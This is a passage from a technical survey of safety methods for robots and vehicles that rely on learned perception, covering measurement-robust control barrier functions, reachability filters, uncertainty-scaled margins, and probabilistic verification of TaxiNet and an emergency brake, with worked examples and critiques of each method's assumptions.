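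Al Makdah and colleagues also took detector errors from CARLA in clear weather and in rain. The proof requires Gaussian errors, which these were not, but the pattern was the same. Of six filters designed for clear weather, the most accurate one lost the most accuracy in rain, relative to its accuracy in clear weather. In a simulated path-following task, a controller with a Kalman filter did better than one with a robust filter under the expected noise, but worse when the noise variance was 25 times as high. Their evidence of the trade-off in complete closed loops is only numerical.

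The theorem covers filters with a fixed gain. A car able to detect rain could raise its assumed variance in response and do better than either fixed filter.

### VISION-SLS

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear robots and detailed camera images. The method learns to compress the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, into a few numbers that help estimate the robot's state.

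They replace the slope with an error bound that varies from place to place. After training, they compare the detector's output with its expected value at many known states and fit a smooth curve above the errors. An optimiser then plans the route and the feedback together. It calculates a tube around the route that contains every state the robot could reach if all errors stay within their bounds, and requires the whole tube to avoid obstacles. The same circularity as before arises over a limited planning period, because a wider tube can include places with larger errors, which widen the tube further. The optimiser therefore has to find tube sizes consistent with the errors inside them.

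Because the planner accounts for the error bound, it can choose a route where the robot's detector works better. In a simulation, an obstruction blocked an overhead camera's view of the middle of a car park. This planner routed the car around the hidden area, while a planner that assumed perfect measurements routed it through.

Leeman and colleagues prove that the robot meets all its constraints for the whole planning period if three kinds of error stay within their bounds: disturbances to its motion, errors from approximating its motion as linear, and detector errors. The detector bound is the hardest to ensure, because the curve fitted to the calibration errors may fall below some of them, at a penalty. In the car park, a curve based on 50 calibration images covered the detector error at 91.4% of 500 randomly chosen test states. Coverage rose to 99% with 500 images and was still 99% with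 1,500, but the proof requires the curve to cover every error along the route. Leeman and colleagues describe the bound as most reliable near the calibration data. They mention two alternatives: slope-type bounds, which are rigorous but usually too cautious, and bounds that hold with a stated probability.

They compared their method with the planner that assumes perfect measurements and with one that seeks out good measurements but keeps no safety margin. They ran each simulated task 50 times from each of 15 starting states. The table shows how often the robot violated a constraint.

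| Task | VISION-SLS (%) | Assumes perfect measurements (%) | No safety margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in light and dark areas | 0 | 9.87 | 12.27 |
| Car with overhead camera | 1.6 | 6.53 | 55.87 |
| Drone with onboard camera | 0 | 0 | 92.8 |
| Humanoid robot doing a backflip, no camera | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The safety margin made the largest difference. Planning for better measurements helped only in the first two tasks, where measurement quality varied a lot from place to place. In the car park, Leeman and colleagues also tried a version of an earlier safety filter that made no formal allowance for errors in its predicted distances to obstacles. It violated constraints in 27.93% of runs.

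The car's 1.6% is 12 of 750 runs. If all the proof's conditions had held, there would have been no such runs, so at least one condition must have failed in them. The most likely reason is an imperfect error bound, given the 99% coverage.

The method also needs a lot of data and computing time. Leeman and colleagues used 300,000 data points to train the car's detector and two million for the drone's. Planning the car's 4.5-second manoeuvre took 3.6 seconds.

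They also tested a small wheeled robot with an onboard camera in a real office. It stayed inside its tube and avoided the furniture in all three runs. This shows that the method can work outside simulation, but even if the runs were independent, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

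## A safety filter whose margin follows the detector's error

Leeman and colleagues' planner accounts for detector error over the whole route, which takes a lot of computing time. A safety filter takes less. It leaves the existing controller in place and changes a proposed action only if that action might take the system out of the safe set. The filter has only an estimate of the state, so it needs a margin for the estimate's error. A fixed margin large enough for the image with the largest error would stop most robots from moving, so several research groups have designed margins that change with the error.

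### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its state is the clearance $d$, and its action is the speed $v$ at which it approaches. A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. Here $h=d$ will do. At every moment the safety filter requires

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. In words, $h$ may fall, but it must fall more slowly the closer it gets to zero. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the speed limit in metres per second equals the clearance in metres. The robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s from half a metre away. The clearance then shrinks no faster than $e^{-t}$ and never reaches zero. If the controller proposes a lower speed, the safety filter leaves it alone. If it proposes a higher one, the safety filter reduces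 it to the limit.

The example assumes the robot can change its speed instantly. For a car, $h$ would also have to account for braking distance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems with disturbances and gives conditions under which the state stays in a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set.

### Adding a margin for the detector

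If a learned detector reports a clearance of 2 m when the true clearance is 1.5 m, this safety filter allows a speed of 2 m/s, which is too fast. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin that prevents this. It assumes that the estimated state $\hat x$ is within an error bound $\epsilon$ of the true state, where $\epsilon$ may differ from image to image.

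Write the rate of change as $\dot h=h_0(x)+h_1(x)u$. Here $u$ is the action, $h_0$ is the rate at which $h$ would change without any action, and $h_1$ is the effect of each unit of action. The measurement-robust condition is

$$h_0(\hat x)+h_1(\hat x)u+\alpha h(\hat x)\ge\epsilon(L_0+L_\alpha)+\epsilon L_1\|u\|.$$

The constants $L_0$, $L_\alpha$ and $L_1$ limit how much $h_0$, $\alpha h$ and $h_1$ can change when the state changes by one unit. The true state is at most $\epsilon$ from the estimate, so the left-hand side can be lower at the true state than at the estimate by at most the amount on the right. An action that satisfies the measurement-robust condition at the estimate therefore satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, and the system stays in the safe set.

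The margin consists of a fixed term, $\epsilon(L_0+L_\alpha)$, and a term that grows with the action, $\epsilon L_1\|u\|$. For the robot at the wall, nothing changes without an action, so $h_0=0$ and $L_0=0$. The effect of speed is the same at every distance, so $L_1=0$ too. Only $L_\alpha$ remains, and it equals 1 per second. The condition becomes

$$v\le(\hat d-\epsilon)\times1\ \text{per second}.$$

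At an estimated clearance of 2 m, the robot may drive at 1.5 m/s if the error bound is 0.5 m, but must stop if the bound is 2 m. The margin reduces performance somewhat even when the bound is correct. For example, if the detector reports clearances 0.5 m too short and the bound is also 0.5 m, the robot stops 1 m from the wall.

The term that grows with the action matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. If the robot approaches the wall at an angle, its heading determines how quickly it closes the gap at a given speed. An error in the estimated heading therefore matters more at high speed, so a violent evasive action can be less safe than a gentle one.

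This worst-case guarantee requires an error bound that holds for every image and constants that are large enough. Dean and colleagues estimated the constants from values on a grid, so the estimates could be too small, like the sampled slope in the previous section. They also assume that a single image determines the whole state, and leave Kalman filters to later work.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that must keep its tilt within limits. The detector was a simple statistical model trained on 800 images. In the run they show, the Segway stayed within its limits with the measurement-robust safety filter and exceeded them with an ordinary filter. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

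### When no action satisfies the condition

If the estimated clearance is 1 m and the error bound 2 m, the formula gives a limit of −1 m/s, so the robot would have to back away from the wall. If it cannot reverse, no permitted action satisfies the condition. For such cases, Dean and colleagues let the safety filter violate the condition, with a high penalty that keeps the violation as small as possible. The robot would then stand still, which is safe in front of a wall, but the formal guarantee no longer applies, and an aircraft in the same situation could not stop.

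Dean and colleagues also calculate how much error a system can tolerate at each state. For a robot that can stop but not reverse, the same reasoning gives a maximum error of half the true clearance, because the estimate may be too short by the full error bound and the margin then subtracts the bound again. The bound may be up to 0.5 m when the robot is 1 m from the wall, but only 10 cm when it is 20 cm away. They recommend collecting more training images where the tolerance is small.

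The measurement-robust condition sometimes rules out every action even though a safe one exists. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single state variable, whose estimate is 1 and whose true value lies between 0.95 and 1.05. No action satisfies the measurement-robust condition, yet $u=2$ satisfies the ordinary condition at every value in the range. Below 1, this action lowers $h$, but the system's own motion makes up for it. Near the upper end, the system's own motion is harmful, but the action makes up for it. The measurement-robust condition adds the two worst cases together, although they never occur at the same state. Tan and colleagues avoid this by checking the combined effect at every possible state.

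Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use a margin that engineers can choose without knowing the error bound. Some action always satisfies their condition if the system has an ordinary control barrier function and its actions are unlimited. However, when errors are large, the method guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged safe set. In the wall example, if the margin is fixed at 0.5 m and the detector overestimates the clearance by 0.8 m, the robot is guaranteed to go no more than 0.3 m beyond the wall's surface, so it may hit the wall. For systems with limited actions, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, ensure that a permitted action always exists by keeping the system in states where a backup controller, verified in advance, could take over.

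All of these methods except Nanayakkara and colleagues' version need an error bound to choose an action. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) estimates one from recorded pairs of true and reported states. The method fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that converts each reported state into a set containing the true state with high probability. The search for a safe controller can fail if very different states lead to the same report, because the set is then too large for any one action to be safe for every state in it. When the search fails, the program lists the reports that caused the failure so that engineers can improve the detector in those cases.

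### GUARDIAN and changes to the image

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates a new range of possible states for every image, assuming that an attacker may have changed each pixel by up to a stated amount.

The method relies on neural-network verification, which calculates bounds on a network's output for all inputs in a given range. For example, suppose a neuron doubles one pixel value and subtracts another. If each value may be off by 0.02, the result may be off by at most 0.06. Verification software computes such bounds layer by layer until it reaches the output. The final bounds hold for every image in the range, including untested ones, but they may be wider than necessary.

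The original image must differ from the received one by no more than the stated amount, so the verified range contains the estimate that the network would have produced without the attack. Because that estimate can still be wrong, Rober and colleagues widen the range by an error bound for unaltered images, which engineers have to establish separately after training. The true state then lies in the widened range.

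Their safety filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead of a control barrier function. Before the vehicle is in use, a program computes a value $V(x)$ for every state that satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big(c(x),\ \max_u\min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the distance to the edge of the region that meets the safety requirement, negative outside it, and $f$ gives the next state after action $u$ and disturbance $w$. The equation describes a game in which the controller chooses the best action against the worst-case disturbance. If $V(x)$ is zero or more, the controller can keep the vehicle safe forever.

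At each step, the safety filter checks whether the proposed action would lead to a state with $V\ge0$ from every state in the range. If so, it allows the action. If not, it substitutes the action that maximizes the lowest resulting $V$. This is often a full-strength action such as a maximum turn, so the intervention can be abrupt.

Rober and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts in the set where $V\ge0$ never leaves it, under two assumptions. First, near the edge of the set, the same direction of action must help keep the vehicle inside in every nearby state. Engineers can check this in advance. Second, the range of possible states must be small enough that no two of them require opposite actions. The vehicle has to check this as it moves. In one of their examples, the vehicle moves along a line between two limits, and the guarantee holds as long as the range does not reach both limits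 at once.

To see why this works, suppose an aircraft is near the left edge of a runway. Steering further right is better in every possible state, and at least one steering angle is safe from the true state, so the maximum right turn must be safe too. This holds even though some of the possible states may already be off the runway, because the true state is not one of them. The argument applies only to systems with a single input, such as one steering angle, because with several inputs there may be no extreme action that is best in every state.

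### GUARDIAN in simulation

Rober and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway with edges 10 m from the centreline. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.021, about 2% of full brightness if the scale runs from 0 to 1. In the run they show, the aircraft stayed on the runway with GUARDIAN and left it without. For a few metres the range of possible states extended past the edge, and the safety filter commanded the sharpest right turn available. The researchers then simulated 100,000 other paths consistent with the verified ranges, and all stayed on the runway.

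Each step took 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, within the 0.1 seconds between images. But the images were only 8 × 16 pixels, and the dashboard images in Dean, Matni and colleagues' simulations had 3,750 times as many pixels. Verification takes longer for larger networks, and a network for full-size images would usually be much larger.

In another test, a small network estimated a robot's position from its distances to four landmarks, and each step took 0.0042 seconds. With the landmarks in a square, the attack had a fairly even effect. When most of them lay along one diagonal, the measurements contained less information about the robot's position across that diagonal, and the same attack caused larger errors. The verified range grew where the errors were larger, so the robot kept further from the boundary there and was less restricted elsewhere. All 20 runs shown for each arrangement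 were safe with GUARDIAN, while some runs with ordinary reachability were not.

The guarantee depends on the assumed size of the attack, which cannot be checked from the received image. It also covers only attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out that such limits describe many real-world effects poorly. If a camera shifts slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white runway marking can go from nearly white to nearly black. A printed pattern on the back of a car also changes a few pixels by a lot, rather than all of them by 2%. Engineers could assume a larger attack to cover such cases, but the verified range might then include almost every state, and the guarantee's assumptions would fail. Estornell and colleagues instead model geometric changes directly.

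### An obstacle with two ways around it

GUARDIAN's assumptions suit a runway better than an open space with an obstacle in the middle. If a robot might be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, it should turn left in some of its possible states and right in others. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) tested this case in simulation. With GUARDIAN, the robot often failed to choose a side before time ran out, and it sometimes collided.

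GUARDIAN also becomes impractical for systems with many state variables, because it computes $V$ on a grid. With 50 points per variable, the taxiing aircraft's three variables need 125,000 grid points. A drone with twelve would need more than $10^{20}$, so Rober and colleagues left GUARDIAN out of their drone tests.

The proposed condition is a compromise between checking one state and checking all of them. It takes the worst case over all possible states for the system's motion without any action, but evaluates the action's effect only at the estimate. This lets the robot commit to one side of an obstacle. The safety filter can then check whether the chosen action is safe in every possible state. The guarantee holds if this check succeeds. Otherwise, the action may still be safe, but there is no proof.

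They also trained a neural network to reproduce this margin, then adjusted it in simulated runs to interfere less. The table gives results for the drone at the larger of two reported error levels, with 1,000 runs per method.

| Margin for estimation error | Collisions (%) | Out of time (%) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary control barrier function) | 17.7 | 0 | 0.47 |
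| Fixed, at the larger of two settings | 3.8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Adjusted during the run | 15.7 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Action must be safe in every possible state | 0 | 2.0 | 45.28 |
| Compromise | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Learned | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The fixed margin comes from Nanayakkara and colleagues, the adjusted margin is a later version of it, and the method that requires safety in every possible state comes from Tan and colleagues. Tan and colleagues' method was nearly as successful as the two new methods, and its main disadvantage here was computing time. The learned margin was fast and caused no collisions, but it has no guarantee and adds a second neural network whose errors nobody has bounded.

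Rober and colleagues then tested the learned margin on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which estimated its position from its own movements, without a camera. It underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with an ordinary control barrier function and in none of ten with the learned margin. With only ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also knew both errors and set the error bound to cover them, which is seldom possible with a learned detector on an unfamiliar image.

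### ATOM-CBF and the uncertainty score

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses unfamiliar inputs without assuming a maximum size for any change. Its margin depends on an uncertainty score that should be high when the detector is likely to be wrong.

They start with calibration recordings from the same source as the training data, for which they know the true states. For each recording $i$, they divide the detector error by the uncertainty score $U_i$, and they keep the largest ratio:

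$$\varphi=\max_i\frac{|\hat x_i-x_i|}{U_i}.$$

During operation, the error bound for a new input is $\varphi$ times its score. If the state has several components, each has its own ratio, and the safety filter combines the resulting bounds into one number. It uses that number as $\epsilon$ in the measurement-robust condition.

For the robot at the wall, suppose the largest ratio is 0.2 m per unit of score. A familiar image with a score of 1 gives an error bound of 0.2 m, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 5 gives a bound of 1 m. At an estimated clearance of 2 m, the speed limit falls from 1.8 to 1 m/s.

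Yun and Azizan tried two ways of computing the score. One uses a deep ensemble, a set of networks (five in this case) with the same structure, trained from different random starting points. The score is the variance of their outputs. The networks mostly agree on images like the training data because they have all learned to fit those data, but nothing in their training forces them to agree on other images. The method requires running five networks at once, and it gives a low score when all five make the same mistake, as redundant detectors sometimes do.

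SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) needs only one network. Training determines some combinations of the network's parameters precisely and others only loosely, because changing the loose ones would hardly affect the network's outputs on the training data. SCOD stores a compressed record of the precisely determined combinations. It gives a new input a high uncertainty score if the output is sensitive to the loosely determined combinations, because the training data then do little to constrain that output.

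### Discarding the extreme ratios

A single recording with a score close to zero can make the largest ratio very large. If the detector is wrong by 10 cm and the score is 0.01, the ratio is 10 m per unit of score, so a familiar image with a score of 1 gets a bound of 10 m. Yun and Azizan therefore discard every calibration recording whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. This removed about 15% of the recordings in one experiment and between 22 and 30% in the other.

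They used SCOD to test the effect of this rule on a simulated F1Tenth car, a small research vehicle. When they widened the limit to five standard deviations, which kept nearly all the recordings, the ratio for distance more than doubled. The share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%, because the larger margin left the car stuck. There were no collisions under either setting.

The rule makes the method usable but weakens the evidence for its safety. In some of the discarded recordings, the detector had a real error and a low score, which is the combination that makes the margin too small. The remaining ratio isn't an upper bound even for the calibration data as a whole.

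### Results on the car and the quadruped

The car's detector estimated the distance and direction of an obstacle from a lidar scan. Yun and Azizan trained it on round obstacles with radii of up to 0.5 m and tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. They ran each method 1,000 times. Coverage is the share of time steps in which the true distance lay within the calculated error bound.

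| Safety filter | Reached the goal (%) | Got stuck (%) | Collided (%) | Coverage for distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control barrier function | 63.6 | 18.4 | 18.0 | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 20.58 |
| ATOM-CBF with a deep ensemble | 33.7 | 66.3 | 0 | 70.27 |

Both scores distinguished new obstacles from familiar ones well. A randomly chosen scan of a new obstacle scored higher than one of a familiar obstacle about 96% of the time with SCOD and more than 99% of the time with the ensemble. The car drove differently with each because the scores rose by different amounts. SCOD's average score rose about 2.5-fold on the new obstacles, while the ensemble's often rose tenfold or more and left the car unable to move.

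With SCOD, the detector's distance error exceeded its calculated bound in almost 80% of time steps, so the central condition of Dean and colleagues' theorem did not hold, and the guarantee does not explain these results. The car probably avoided collisions for other reasons. The control barrier function compares the car's direction of travel with the angle that the obstacle takes up, so a distance error matters only through that angle, and an underestimate makes the car more careful. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal. That is reasonable for a method they present as empirical, but it means that the absence of collisions has been shown only for this car and these obstacles.

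The other experiment simulated a Unitree Go2 with a camera. Its detector was trained on clear scenes containing a sphere and tested with a cube in simulated fog. An ordinary control barrier function led to collisions in 2% of runs in clear scenes and 97% in fog. With ATOM-CBF, none of the 100 runs in fog ended in a collision for either score. The controller deliberately steered the robot towards the obstacle. Because the robot had no goal to reach, a filter that simply stopped it would have achieved the same result.

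### Wrong with a low score

Both experiments involved a distribution shift that raised the score sharply. Yun and Azizan state that the method's safety depends on how reliably the score detects novel inputs. Even a score that detects them perfectly isn't necessarily proportional to the error, and a ratio measured on familiar data may be too small for unfamiliar data. The conformal methods covered later replace the largest ratio with a bound that holds with a stated probability, but only for data from the same source as the calibration data. Yun and Azizan decided against such a bound because it would lose its meaning after the distribution shifts they care about.

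In the wall example, suppose the true clearance is 0.5 m, but the detector reports 2 m and the score is only 1, as for a familiar image. The error bound is still 0.2 m, so the safety filter allows 1.8 m/s. If the detector keeps overestimating the clearance by 1.5 m and the score does not rise, the robot can hit the wall in about a third of a second.

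## A taxiing aircraft and an emergency brake checked before use with measured error rates

Another approach allows for some errors coming without warning. Engineers measure how often the detector makes each kind of error and calculate, before the vehicle goes into service, how likely those errors are to cause an accident. The network can be any size because engineers don't need to look inside it.

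### A table in place of the camera and the network

Engineers first divide the possible states into a finite number of cells. They then take test images whose true states they know and count the detector's reports. If the detector reported $y$ for $n(s,y)$ of the images taken in cell $s$, the estimated probability of that report is

$$p(y\mid s)=\frac{n(s,y)}{\sum_{y'}n(s,y')}.$$

The table of counts, called a confusion matrix in machine learning, replaces both the camera and the network in the analysis. Unlike the Kalman filter's single variance $R$, it can describe errors that are biased or vary by state.

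The other parts of the system are ordinary software and physics. The controller chooses the action $g(y)$ after the report $y$, and the motion model gives the next state $f(s,g(y))$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is therefore the total probability of all reports that would make the controller steer there:

$$M(s,s')=\sum_{y:\,f(s,g(y))=s'}p(y\mid s).$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one.

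For example, suppose an aircraft can be in the left, middle or right third of a taxiway. When the detector reports "left", the controller moves the aircraft one third to the right, and the reverse for "right". After "middle" it holds its course. The detector has these error rates:

| True position | Reports "left" | Reports "middle" | Reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
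| Middle | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

At each step, the aircraft has a 10% chance of moving to one side if it is in the middle, and a 10% chance of leaving the taxiway if it is on either side. If it starts in the middle, its chance of leaving is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% within two steps and 25.5% within 30 steps. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, do the same calculation for models with thousands of transitions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses the same kind of table to build a shield that blocks risky actions while the system runs.

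### TaxiNet on the taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading relative to it. The model divides the offset into five cells, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three, each about 23 degrees wide. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

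The tables came from 11,108 test images. TaxiNet output the correct offset cell for 62% of them and the correct heading cell for 70%. Many of the errors may not be dangerous, since an aircraft far to the left still gets the right correction if TaxiNet estimates that it is slightly to the left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime monitor that checks the network's neuron values against rules. They searched for rules that separate the images TaxiNet tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. If an image breaks the rules, the system discards the output and tries again with a new image. Of the test images, 9,125 (82%) passed.

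The paper plots the failure probabilities but doesn't list them. A hand calculation for 30 steps, using the paper's published model code, gives about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway without the monitor and 14% with it. The chance of turning too far falls from about 26% to 13%. All four figures are far too high for an airport, but the differences indicate how much the monitor could help without retraining.

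The benefit depends on whether rejection of the second image is independent of rejection of the first. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 176 attempts. But if dim light caused the first rejection, the next image will probably be rejected too.

### What a limited number of images can prove

The entries in such a table are only estimates. If a detector misses no obstacles in 300 images, its estimated miss rate is zero, and a model built on that estimate contains no misses. Yet a detector that misses 1% of obstacles still has about a 5% chance of missing none in 300 images, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. At 95% confidence, the 300 images therefore rule out only miss rates above about 1%.

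The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of misses. For $k$ misses in $n$ independent images, its upper limit $p_U$ is the miss rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have probability $a/2$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\frac a2.$$

The lower limit uses the probability of $k$ or more misses in the same way. With $a=0.05$, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, even for small samples. The interval allows for errors in both directions, so its upper limit after 300 images without a miss is 1.2%.

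A table with more cells has more intervals that could be wrong, so it needs a smaller $a$. Dividing $a$ by the number of cells keeps the probability that at least one interval is wrong below 5%. With 40 cells, this raises the upper limit for a cell with 300 images and no misses to 2.4%. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also works with error rates known only to lie within limits.

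### An emergency brake in simulation

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, but an interval for a whole cell covers only the cell's average error rate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, also address variation within each cell. They studied a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with the YOLO11 detector deciding in each frame whether the obstacle is there. If YOLO11 detects it, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on speed and distance. If YOLO11 misses it, the car does not brake in that frame. The model has no tracker to fill in missed detections, and it leaves out errors in the measured distance.

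The method divides the distance to the obstacle into cells and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. It then fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to the detection rate over all distances. Finally, it extends each cell's interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that cell.

One of their synthetic detectors detects the obstacle 50% of the time at 35 m and 38% at 40 m, so the correction for the cell between those distances is 12 percentage points. If the data gave an interval of 40 to 48% for that cell, widening it by 12 points at each end would give 28 to 60%. A cell only 1 m wide would need a correction of about 2.5 points, but it would contain fewer images, so its original interval would be wider.

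The result is an interval Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that some transitions are not fixed and each probability may lie anywhere in its interval. Those transitions are not fixed because one cell covers many exact distances and speeds, which can lead to different next cells. The model checker uses the transitions and probabilities that make a crash most likely.

The proof that this calculation is conservative has three steps. First, with the stated confidence, every Clopper–Pearson interval contains its cell's average detection rate. Second, if the regression correction is at least as large as the real variation inside each cell, the widened intervals contain the detection rate at every exact distance. Third, the model therefore allows every step the real car can take, at its real probability, so the car is at least as safe as the model's worst case. The guarantee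 combines a probability that the data gave valid intervals with a limit on the probability of a crash if they did.

Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images in the CARLA simulator from 500 approaches at 6 m/s. To measure the true crash rate, they ran another 500 approaches with the brake active, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. In 330 of these, the car came within the 5 m minimum distance, which counted as a crash, so the true crash rate is between 62 and 70% at 95% confidence.

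For every cell width tested, the full method's range of safety probabilities contained the whole confidence interval from these runs. Simple estimates without confidence intervals never contained the true value. Confidence intervals without the regression correction worked only for narrow cells. The regression's own confidence intervals failed for narrow cells because YOLO11's detection rate did not follow an exact logistic curve.

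This is good evidence that both corrections matter, but a wide enough range will contain almost any true value, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges are quite conservative for wide cells. The brake was also very unsafe, and an engineer who wants to put one into service needs to confirm a crash probability close to zero, which is much harder.

The proof also relies on an unverified assumption about the regression. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their case studies, and they leave its theoretical analysis to future work. The obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius, so the data provide little evidence about other obstacles, such as a grey lorry.

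Clopper–Pearson intervals require independent samples, but each run contributed about 360 images, or roughly nine for every 5 m of distance, so the images may not be independent. If the detector always gave the same result on all nine, the 4,300 images would contain only as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the interval before the regression correction should be about three times as wide.

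### Ten misses in a row

Both the TaxiNet chain and the braking model draw a new detector error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They can represent errors that become more frequent at long range, but not errors that persist because of something the state leaves out, such as dirt on the lens or the obstacle's colour.

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and a crash requires ten misses in a row. The probability of ten misses in ten given frames depends almost entirely on how often one miss leads to another:

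| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 26 |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 1 in 10 |

All four detectors have the same miss rate, so a table of error rates cannot distinguish them. Confidence intervals don't help either. If 300 images without a miss limit the miss rate to 1%, assuming that misses are independent gives a probability of at most $10^{-20}$ for ten misses in a row. No test with 300 images could support such a number, so nearly all of the apparent safety comes from the independence assumption.

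Long runs of misses matter even more when the system uses a tracker. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a 10% miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row is $10^{-14}$ if the misses are independent, but about 2.5% if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

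Independence between errors in different frames is nevertheless a common assumption. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) proposes a safety metric that raises the miss rate to the power of the number of frames available before a collision. *The missing link* instead lets the formula that relates single-frame errors to runs of errors vary with conditions. For instance, a car's reflective surface can cause errors that persist across frames.

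Dependence between misses can sometimes make a crash less likely. If a single miss in ten frames were enough to cause a crash, independent misses at a 10% rate would cause one 65% of the time, and fully dependent misses only 10% of the time. But most driving software is designed to tolerate brief errors, so long runs of misses are usually the greater danger.

An optimistic assumption can still help show that a system is unsafe. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) treats independence between overestimates of distance in neighbouring frames as the best case, because they are likely to be positively correlated. If a car misses its safety target even in that case, engineers can reject it without knowing how strong the correlation is.

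They can also add the missing information to the state. A model with separate error rates for frames that follow a miss and frames that follow a detection would distinguish the four detectors above. It would need twice as many rows, with enough data for each, and would still not capture longer-lasting causes that the previous frame's result doesn't reveal.

### Lighting that lasts

Lighting is one cause of persistent errors that engineers can identify in advance. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each. TaxiNet reported the correct heading cell for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet recognised this 499 times and reported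 that the aircraft had turned to one particular side 621 times.

They then calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, and they assumed the worst starting positions for the remaining cases.

| Lighting | Probability of failure (%) |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0 |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3 |
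| Dark, then bright | 36.8 |
| Dark throughout | 55.1 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7 |

The last row shows the result of using a single table for all images, which treats the lighting as if it kept switching between day and night while the aircraft taxis. This overstates the risk on a bright taxiway by a factor of ten and understates it on a dark one by almost half.

Engineers often don't know the order of conditions in advance, so Watson and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any order. They look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. Whatever the lighting, the probability of failure in the next period is at most $\epsilon$, and an aircraft that survives the period is again in the set. The probability of failure within $k$ periods is then at most

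$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark periods, they found such a set with $\epsilon=0.306$. This bounds the failure probability at 52% after two periods and 84% after five. With bright periods only, $\epsilon$ can be as low as 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten periods. The bound is valid but not tight, and for a simulated race car on arbitrary tracks it was nearly useless, at 74% for a single segment. Calculations for fixed tracks were more informative. Four right turns had a failure probability of at most 6.9%, compared with 33.8% for four left turns, so designers would know to improve left turns.

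Separate tables remove only the dependence caused by lighting. Watson and colleagues still assume that the lighting and the cell together determine the probability of every report. If a wet patch confuses TaxiNet for several seconds, the model treats those errors as independent. An expert also has to list the relevant conditions beforehand and collect images for each one.

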